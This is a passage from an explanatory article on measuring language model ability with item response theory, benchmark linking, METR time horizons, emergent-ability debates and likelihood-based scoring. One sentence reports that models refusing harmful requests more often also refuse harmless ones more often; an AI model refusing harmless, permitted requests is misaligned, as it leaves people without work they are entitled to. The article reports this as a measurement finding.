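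An item's difficulty can also change between languages. Even after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the knowledge items were significantly easier or harder than in English. The share was highest for Swahili on the knowledge benchmark, at 69%. A tester can retranslate or remove the affected items, but only after collecting answers in the language concerned.

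### One number for many skills

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single ability, so a model with a higher ability must have a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show how real models break this rule. On a reasoning benchmark of 5,761 items, the scores of two versions of Llama 3 70B differed by seven correct answers. One version was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction, so no single ability can describe both differences.

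Models can differ even within one task. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous edits to names, and the two differed by only four correct answers in total. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. Some apparent differences in skill may therefore reflect a preference for a particular answer letter.

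Hofmann and colleagues ran into the problem when they estimated a single ability for each model across all six benchmarks. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, but its estimated ability rose because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They switched to estimating a separate ability for each benchmark. Allowing two to five abilities within a benchmark brought no consistent improvement, which suggests one per benchmark was a reasonable compromise for their data.

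A single ability score would not be enough everywhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing requests, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

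A small model trained for one subject could do especially badly on an adaptive test that measures all subjects as a single ability. If it fails the first few questions because they come from other subjects, the test moves on to easier ones and may never reach the hard questions it could have answered. A separate adaptive test for each subject would avoid this, but it would require more questions per model and enough past answers in every subject to calibrate the questions.

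## Putting tests of different difficulty on one scale

Adaptive testing needs a record of which questions each past model got right, but developers usually publish only total scores. A statistical method called linking can still use totals from several tests to place weak and strong models on one scale, as long as some models have taken more than one of the tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked dozens of benchmarks in this way. They treat a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question, and predict a model's score as

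score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is the S-curve from earlier and the slope does for a benchmark what discrimination does for a single item. The table applies the formula to two invented tests with a slope of 4, using the abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for four real models.

| Model | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 1.0) | Hard test (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
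| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 83% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 92% | 3% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 99.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.9% | 65% |

Only the easy test separates Claude 2.0 from GPT-4, and only the hard test separates o3 from GPT-5. If the hard test had 200 questions, Claude 2.0 would answer about two correctly and GPT-4 about five, a gap that could easily be luck.

Suppose that Claude 2.0 took only the easy test, GPT-5 took only the hard one, and GPT-4 took both. The logarithm of GPT-4's odds of success is 2.4 on the easy test and −3.6 on the hard one. Dividing by the slope of 4 puts GPT-4 0.6 units above the easy test and 0.9 units below the hard one, so the hard test is 1.5 units harder. Claude 2.0's score of 83% puts it 0.4 units above the easy test, and GPT-5's score of 65% puts it 0.15 units above the hard one. GPT-5 is therefore 1.5 + 0.15 − 0.4 = 1.25 units ahead of Claude 2.0, although the two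 never took the same test.

This calculation assumes the slopes are known. If the hard test's slope were unknown, at least two models would have to take both tests, and a third would be needed to check the result.

The link also depends on how precise the scores behind it are, and GPT-4's 3% on the hard test is imprecise. On a test of 100 questions, 3% is three correct answers. With slightly worse luck, GPT-4 might have answered only one correctly, and the estimated distance between the tests would have been 0.28 units larger. Every model that had taken only the hard test would then have been placed 0.28 units higher relative to Claude 2.0.

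No other model would have linked the two tests much better. Even a model halfway between them would score 95% on one and 5% on the other, so every model is on a flat part of at least one curve. A third test of medium difficulty would fix this. If its difficulty were 1.75 and its slope also 4, GPT-4 would score 92% on the easy test and 35% on the medium one, while o1-mini (ability 2.16) would score 84% on the medium test and 20% on the hard one. Those four scores would connect the easy test to the hard one without relying on any score close to 0% or 100%. A collection of benchmarks needs such intermediate tests all the way down the difficulty scale if it is to include weak models, and a tester who discards the medium test because the best models have mastered it loses the link between the easy and hard tests.

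### Fitting 1,324 scores at once

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. The average model had about seven scores. They estimated everything together:

1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Use the formula to predict each of the 1,324 scores.
3. Square the prediction errors and add them up, with a small penalty for extreme values.
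4. Adjust the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the total stops falling.

This takes a computer only a few seconds and requires no new tests. As with single questions, the scores alone don't determine the scale, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's ability of 1.60 thus corresponds to a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 to 93%. The estimates changed very little when they used other benchmarks as the reference.

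The fit estimates 253 numbers: 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less the two fixed values. With about five scores for each number, a good match to the data could come from overfitting. Cross-validation is a better check because it measures how well the formula predicts scores it was not fitted to. Those predictions explained 86% of the variation in the scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but the error is larger than the gap between Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 on the easy test above.

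The second check used METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of software tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, more than the combined scale, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a close fit to ten points is easy to get by chance.

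### Weak models on the combined scale

The combined scale is least certain where scores are close to zero. One reason, besides chance, is that distances there depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores just as well as the S-curve. The two shapes give similar results in the middle of a test. But on the hard test in the example, the S-curve gives a gap of 0.2 units between Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, while a straight line as steep as the middle of that curve would give a gap of only about 0.015. The benchmark scores don't determine which distance is right.

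Least-squares fitting adds to this because it penalizes a two-point error equally at every score, even though two points near the floor can represent a large difference in ability. The fit will therefore match a weak model's 1% score less accurately if that slightly improves the match to another model's 50%.

Guessing can also make weak models look better than they are, because the formula has no term for it. A score of 25% always translates into an ability 1.1/slope below the benchmark's difficulty. On a four-option test with a difficulty of 1.0 and a slope of 4, any model that scored 25% by guessing would get an ability of 0.73, however weak it was. Rescaling the scores first so that guessing counts as zero removes this bias, but a model at the guessing score still has no measurable position.

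Like Epoch AI's index, the main analysis required at least four scores per model and left out results from before 2023. Requiring fewer scores produced similar estimates overall, but gave more models implausibly high or low abilities. Adding back about 100 older results reduced the estimated progress of the best models from 0.55 to 0.42 units per year.

With those results included, GPT-4 is about 0.6 units ahead of an early version of GPT-3, and GPT-5 is about 1.0 ahead of GPT-4. Many users thought the first jump was larger. They may have underestimated the second because smaller releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 spread the improvement out, but Ho and colleagues also warn that sparse data make the early estimates unreliable.

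Poor coverage of small models has consequences for questions about the frontier too. To find out how fast training methods are improving, Ho and colleagues first had to work out how much ability a model gains from more computing power alone. They used the equation

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of several sizes trained in the same way, and they had only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Since b rose by 0.297 per year among the best models, the compute needed to reach a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But with the k from Llama 2 alone the factor is about 4, and with the k from Llama 3.1 it is about 20. Allowing for the other uncertainties, the range runs from 1 to 50.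 Scores for a few more families of small models would narrow it considerably.

### New tests look too hard

Difficulty estimates have a similar weakness at the top of the scale. Most models score near zero on a new benchmark, and those scores give very little information about where the steep part of its curve lies. Suppose GPT-5 scores 2% on a new test. The test's difficulty is 3.6 if its slope is 4, but 4.6 if its slope is 2. If the best models improve by 0.55 units per year, they would take almost two years longer to reach 50% in the second case.

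Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The estimates should improve once stronger models reach the middle of the curve. Easy tests have the equivalent problem when only strong models have taken them and nearly all score close to 100%. This problem won't correct itself in the same way, because testers rarely run weak models on old tests.

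### One number for many kinds of model

Describing each model by a single ability also assumes that models don't have different strengths. Luo and colleagues found exceptions within one benchmark, and there are also exceptions between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its estimated ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

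They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two separate patterns explained most of the variation in scores. One was close to general ability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

Estimating more abilities per model would describe specialists better but require much more data. With four abilities per model, and four slopes and a difficulty per benchmark, the analyst would have to estimate about 900 numbers from the same 1,324 scores. Many combinations would match the scores almost equally well, so the analyst would have to add assumptions to choose among them. Those assumptions would matter most for models with the fewest results.

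Using whole benchmarks instead of questions also makes a benchmark's weight depend on how it is divided. If someone split MMLU into two halves and entered both, MMLU would count twice, even though the models' answers would be the same. Using results for each question would solve this, but many benchmark developers have never released them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index and adds new results as they appear. It rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The scale has no maximum, and a 10-point step should represent the same gain in ability anywhere on it. A model's value can shift a little even without new tests of that model, because every new score changes the joint fit.

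Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the interval spans more than one doubling. It extends further up than down, probably because fewer tests were hard enough to limit the estimate from above. For a weak model that scores near zero on most tests, the interval would probably extend further down.

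Epoch AI notes on its index page that benchmarks with shallow curves can distinguish between models over a wider range of ability. If a test has a slope of 4, a model scores between 5% and 95% when its ability is within about 0.74 units of the test's difficulty. With a slope of 2, the range is twice as wide. Epoch AI requires a model to have two scores in this band to get a single-field index. This excludes strong models that have mastered the available tests as well as weak ones that can't do them, so a small model may need a separate set of easier benchmarks to qualify.

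The field indices partly address the complaint about specialists. A model with a general value of 155 might have 160 in mathematics, meaning that its mathematics scores are those expected of a model with a general value of 160. But the benchmarks for mathematics and software engineering all come from the general index. Only the cybersecurity index uses many tests of its own, and a model can appear there without the four results needed for a general value. Outside cybersecurity, a small model built for one purpose could still get a low value even if it serves that purpose very well.

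The index may instead overstate the ability of open models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for such tuning across all developers by comparing benchmarks that the large developers report with ones that they don't. They found abilities only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

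### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, takes the difficulty of a task from people instead of inferring it from the results of AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It is not the length of time the model works. The steps are as follows:

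1. Pay software engineers and other professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours.
2. Run the model on each task several times. METR now uses six runs.
3. Fit the curve log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t), where p is the chance of success and t is the human time.
4. Find the time at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β).

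If t is in minutes, α is 4 and β is 0.8, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same curve reaches 80% success at just under 10 minutes, so the horizon is much shorter for anyone who needs reliable results.

The original set had 170 tasks from three collections. Two of them, HCAST and RE-Bench, contain substantial software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues added the third, a collection of very short tasks called Software Atomic Actions, because models as weak as GPT-2 would otherwise have failed almost everything.

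Suppose two weak models have horizons of about 4 and 8 seconds and the same β of 0.8. They would succeed on 2% and 4% of tasks that take a person two minutes, but on 50% and 69% of tasks that take a person 4 seconds. Very short tasks therefore let us rank two models that would be almost impossible to separate on ordinary programming problems.

Human times also let METR distinguish a two-hour task from a ten-hour one before any model has solved either. However, METR has to test each model itself, which usually takes at least one to two weeks, while Ho and colleagues can reuse scores that others have published.

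### What a minute is worth

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, using a flexible curve shared by all the models.

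The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be an artifact of the fit.

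This matters most for older and weaker models. GPT-4 has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, the step from 4 to 15 minutes may be quite a small gain. Models in this range may still be in the right order, but the ratios between their horizons exaggerate the differences.

The human times are also uncertain. People typically made about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time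 changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that shifts all the models together does not change the trend.

Even an accurate horizon leaves out a lot about how a model performs on individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs a model for one of those tasks would learn more from its results on that task than from its horizon.

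### Where METR's scale ends

METR extended the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The short tasks in the set make it possible to measure weak models, but METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 (METR, 2026). It skipped some others because they were far from the frontier when they came out and were unlikely to change the trend.

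The longer tasks also soon became too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks and to their human completion times, which are more often guesses. Understanding AI adds that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest.

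When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older, weaker models changed less. The tests included plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the older models' horizons, so their estimates depended less on the choice of method.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing set of 228 tasks. Some forecasters have estimated longer time horizons by converting newer models' values on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these estimates with internal figures from two AI companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because the companies measured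 real research work, which is messier. But a conversion fitted to models with horizons of minutes or hours is also weak evidence for claims about much longer tasks.

METR released a new version in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. These additions extend the scale upwards but don't improve it for weaker models.

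## Scoring small models when they get almost everything wrong

METR could rank very weak models only after it added tasks that take a person a few seconds. But easier tasks aren't always necessary, because two models can fail the same hard question by very different margins. A score that gives credit only for a perfect answer doesn't measure that difference.

Suppose an answer has five tokens, such as the digits of a five-digit number, and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table shows what to expect from five such models on a test of 100 questions.

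| Chance per token | Whole answer right | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 | Tokens right, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 97% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 78% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 250 |
| 0.7 | 17% | almost none | 350 |
| 0.9 | 59% | almost none | 450 |

With all-or-nothing scoring, the first two models will both score 0% about three times out of four, although the second is more than seven times as likely to answer any given question correctly. The test would need about 3,100 questions for the first model to get one right on average. Counting correct tokens separates the two models easily, since the expected gap is 50 tokens and its standard error is about 14.

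### Whether sudden jumps in ability are real

The same table shows how steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 per token adds 3 points to the score, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 56. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and its appearance couldn't be predicted from the small models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such abilities come from the choice of metric.

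"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models of the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. When an answer had to be exactly right, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. Counting wrong tokens in the same outputs showed smooth improvement instead. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers.

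Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher listed by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and whether the model ranked the correct multiple-choice option highest. They also created a sudden jump in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. They did not claim that real jumps never happen.

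The argument depends on the chance per token rising smoothly, and most of the later replies challenge that assumption. One objection is to the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the full range of scores by the size of a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point jump at the end. The screening may have missed real jumps, but the 92% figure doesn't depend on that screening.

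*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU and three other benchmarks, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained under a smoother metric, the probability a model gives to the correct option, which started to rise at the same point as accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

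A small model's score can also depend on the random seed used in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that learned the skill and a group that didn't, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the most common result jumped, but the average over all runs rose more gradually because the share of successful runs was growing.

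Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split on MMLU. They reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with 80 different seeds and retrained each copy on a mixture with 10% MMLU data. Some copies ended near 0% because they couldn't produce a valid answer letter, while others reached 25% or more. A near-zero score from a single weak model may therefore partly reflect its seed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of real jumps. The team followed models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten seeds for each size. On a task of repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models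 never did.

The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the previous checkpoint, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. A finer metric can therefore show progress that a score of zero hides, though models may make very little progress before a real jump.

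### Likelihood and answer format

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can therefore give it a question with the correct answer and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. The result is the answer's likelihood, which is above zero even if the model would almost never produce that answer.

Likelihoods can be tiny, so testers usually convert them to bits. One bit corresponds to a probability of 1/2, and each additional bit halves the probability, so fewer bits are better. For the first two models in the table, a correct answer would take 11.6 and 8.7 bits. Dividing by the length of the answer in bytes gives bits per byte, which makes long and short answers easier to compare.

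Likelihood also allows a different way of scoring multiple-choice questions. In the usual lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks A, B, C or D. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The tester appends the text of each option in turn, and the option with the highest likelihood, usually adjusted for length, counts as the model's answer.

Madaan and colleagues compared the formats on MMLU, using the ten 7-billion-parameter models from their seed experiment. They measured how steadily scores rose over 21 checkpoints, on a scale where 1 means that every checkpoint outscored all the earlier ones and 0 means no trend. The cloze version reached 0.95 and the lettered version only 0.09. After training, the models averaged 37.5% on the cloze version and 25.9% on the lettered one, where guessing earns 25%. The models had apparently learned some of the answers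 but not yet how to match them to letters.

Scoring the lettered version by the probability of the correct option instead of by accuracy raised its steadiness only to 0.15. A finer metric helps little if the model can't handle the format.

The advantage reverses later in training. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its lettered score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored 78.7% in the lettered format and 60.6% in the cloze format. A cloze prompt doesn't list the alternatives, so the model can't compare them or rule any out. But the two scores had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models, so a weak model's cloze score still gives some indication of the ability that the lettered test measures in strong ones.

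Given these results, the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may partly reflect models learning to use the answer letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. The threshold also appeared on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice, but the researchers scored it only by exact match. The repetition task avoids both problems, so it is better evidence of a real jump.

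### When the format decides the result

For very small models, the choice of format can reverse a conclusion. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested how quantisation affects the performance of eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory.

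Some of the models chose answers mostly by position. On HaluEval, a model must choose between a correct answer and a made-up one, and the released version always puts the correct answer first. SmolLM2-135M's lettered score was 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when the researchers reversed it. Its cloze score was 47.6%, slightly below chance. TinyLlama-1.1B preferred the second position, so its lettered score rose from 18.8% to 80.2% after the reversal. A leaderboard that used only the original order would have put the smaller model far ahead.

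Quantisation changed these preferences, which made its effect on accuracy hard to measure. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, reducing the precision to 4 bits changed accuracy by:

- +9.8 points with cloze scoring that averaged the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens
- +0.8 points with cloze scoring that added them up
- −13.6 points with letters in the original order
- −7.3 points with letters, averaged over both orders

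Across 64 such comparisons, the changes under cloze scoring correlated at only 0.10 with the changes under lettered scoring. If random noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation would have been about 0.77. Showing every option in every position didn't bring the two formats into agreement, so position preference can't explain the whole difference.

Cloze scoring is not always better for small models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, four of the eight models scored higher with letters, including two with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, while three others fell to chance. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't show which format a model can handle. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the formats measure different mixtures of knowledge and position preference.

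### Signal and noise

A developer who compares training datasets needs to know which benchmarks and metrics can separate small models reliably. Hofmann and colleagues changed which questions each checkpoint answered, whereas *Signal and Noise* looks for benchmarks and scoring rules that work better for all the models at once. It defines two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

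noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoints / their average score

The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing power, divided by the group's average score. The noise is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training, divided by its average score over that period. If 25 models score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, the signal is 6/33, or about 0.18. If a typical model's last checkpoints vary by 0.5 points around 33%, the noise is 0.5/33, or about 0.015, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

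The models came from *DataDecide*, which trained one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and three seeds, for a total of 1,050. Training them took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, a decision is correct if the dataset that scores higher with the small models also scores higher with the largest ones. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

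How often the small models led to the right decision depended heavily on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy, the researchers could make good decisions using very little computing power. With BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their predictions beat chance only when they used partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more efficient than ranking models of one small size.

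*Signal and Noise* reports a correlation of 0.79 between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and its share of correct decisions. Signal (how widely scores spread across models) and noise (how much each score fluctuates) each correlated only weakly with correct decisions alone. A benchmark can separate models reliably only if their scores differ by more than they fluctuate. The ratio leaves more than a third of the variation in correct decisions between benchmarks unexplained.

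Switching from the usual metric to bits per byte brought the largest improvements. The table shows results for using models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. Minerva MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, HumanEval and MBPP contain programming problems, and PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct decisions, usual metric | Correct decisions, bits per byte |
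|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

The small models solved almost nothing on the two mathematics benchmarks, so decisions based on the usual metric were no better than chance. Scoring in bits per byte made both benchmarks usable and improved decisions on 90% of all the benchmarks.

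However, the definition of a correct decision applies the same metric to the small and large models, so the last column shows how well bits per byte at one size predicts bits per byte at another. Predicting how many problems the large model will solve is harder, and *DataDecide* tested this too. On programming, the small models' likelihoods predicted which large models would solve more problems in about 80% of comparisons. On mathematics, they remained close to useless unless the researchers also judged the large models by likelihood. The gains for mathematics in the table may therefore not help a developer who wants a model that solves more problems.

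The other two changes helped less. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios improved decisions by 2.6 percentage points, even though the test became much shorter. For AutoBencher, a benchmark generated by a language model, keeping six subjects added 5 points. *Signal and Noise* suggests a low ratio may point to faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

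Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9% to 71.3% when all 30 benchmarks were combined into one score. On most individual benchmarks, the change was less than a percentage point in either direction. The method takes very little extra work if the developer has already saved and tested the checkpoints.

None of these changes can make up for poor training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that very small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tried four random settings would have a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger, so the smaller model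 could look worse than it needs to on any metric.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

A tester can also measure a very low success rate directly by letting the model try the same question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version PassUntil. They sample answers from the model until r are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

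The method can detect success rates around 1 in 100,000, but it takes many attempts. The first model in the five-token example would need about 3,100 attempts per question to succeed once, or more than 300,000 for the whole test of 100 questions, compared with 100 in an ordinary test. To limit the number of attempts, Hu and colleagues stopped after one or two successes and allowed at most 100,000 attempts per question.

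Stopping after one success makes the estimates too high on average, because a lucky success on the tenth attempt counts as a rate of 10%. For a true rate of 0.03%, the average of 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, is about eight times too high. Stopping after two successes and using 1/(K − 1) would remove this bias but would take twice as many attempts on average.

The method can still produce useful predictions. Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how often a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve HumanEval's programming problems. They predicted 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. For this prediction, they used likelihoods to fill in results for problems that the small models almost never solved. Their other predictions were less exact. On a task of guessing films from emojis, they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%.

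On three of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, even 100,000 attempts were too few for at least one of the smallest models to succeed once. On the other five, success rates rose smoothly but faster and faster, which the researchers' standard formula didn't capture, so an ability can be hard to predict even without a sudden jump.

Repeated sampling works best when a computer can check each answer, as with programming problems. It is unsuitable for multiple choice, because a model that knows nothing will guess the right one of four options after about four attempts.

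### What likelihood leaves out

A better likelihood score doesn't always mean better answers. If a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% but still assigns 60% to a wrong one, its score improves but its most probable answer is still wrong. Many questions also have several good answers. A programming problem can have thousands of correct solutions, and a model that prefers a different one from the reference will get a poor likelihood score. Hu and colleagues point out that a loss of 1.0 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so a tester has to measure how loss relates to accuracy separately for each task.

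Likelihood may also partly measure familiarity with a subject. In *DataDecide*, the combined probability of all the options was often as good a guide for small models as the probability of the correct one. A model trained on a lot of biology text will assign a higher probability to any biological answer, even a false one. Measuring this familiarity is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy tended to become the better guide as the trial models approached full size.

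Scoring models by the likelihood they assign to reference answers is a bigger problem for a public leaderboard than for a single developer. Lourie and colleagues cite research showing that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. Models from different companies are trained on different data, so one may get a better likelihood simply because its data resembled the reference answers in style.

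Another obstacle is that many commercial services don't report the probability of an answer supplied by the tester. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run their experiments on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private. Testers can calculate likelihoods for open models they run on their own computers, which include most small models. But comparing one of these with a closed model at the top of a leaderboard usually still requires a test that both can answer in writing.

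## Leaderboards that report more than a rank

The operator of a leaderboard can make it more useful to people who need small or cheap models without changing how it scores each answer. One way is to report how much memory, electricity and time each model uses. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* points out that most leaderboards ignore these when ranking models, although they matter to the people who use the models. It gives the example of DistilBERT, a version of the language model BERT that is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. A table sorted by accuracy alone doesn't reflect the savings in size and time.

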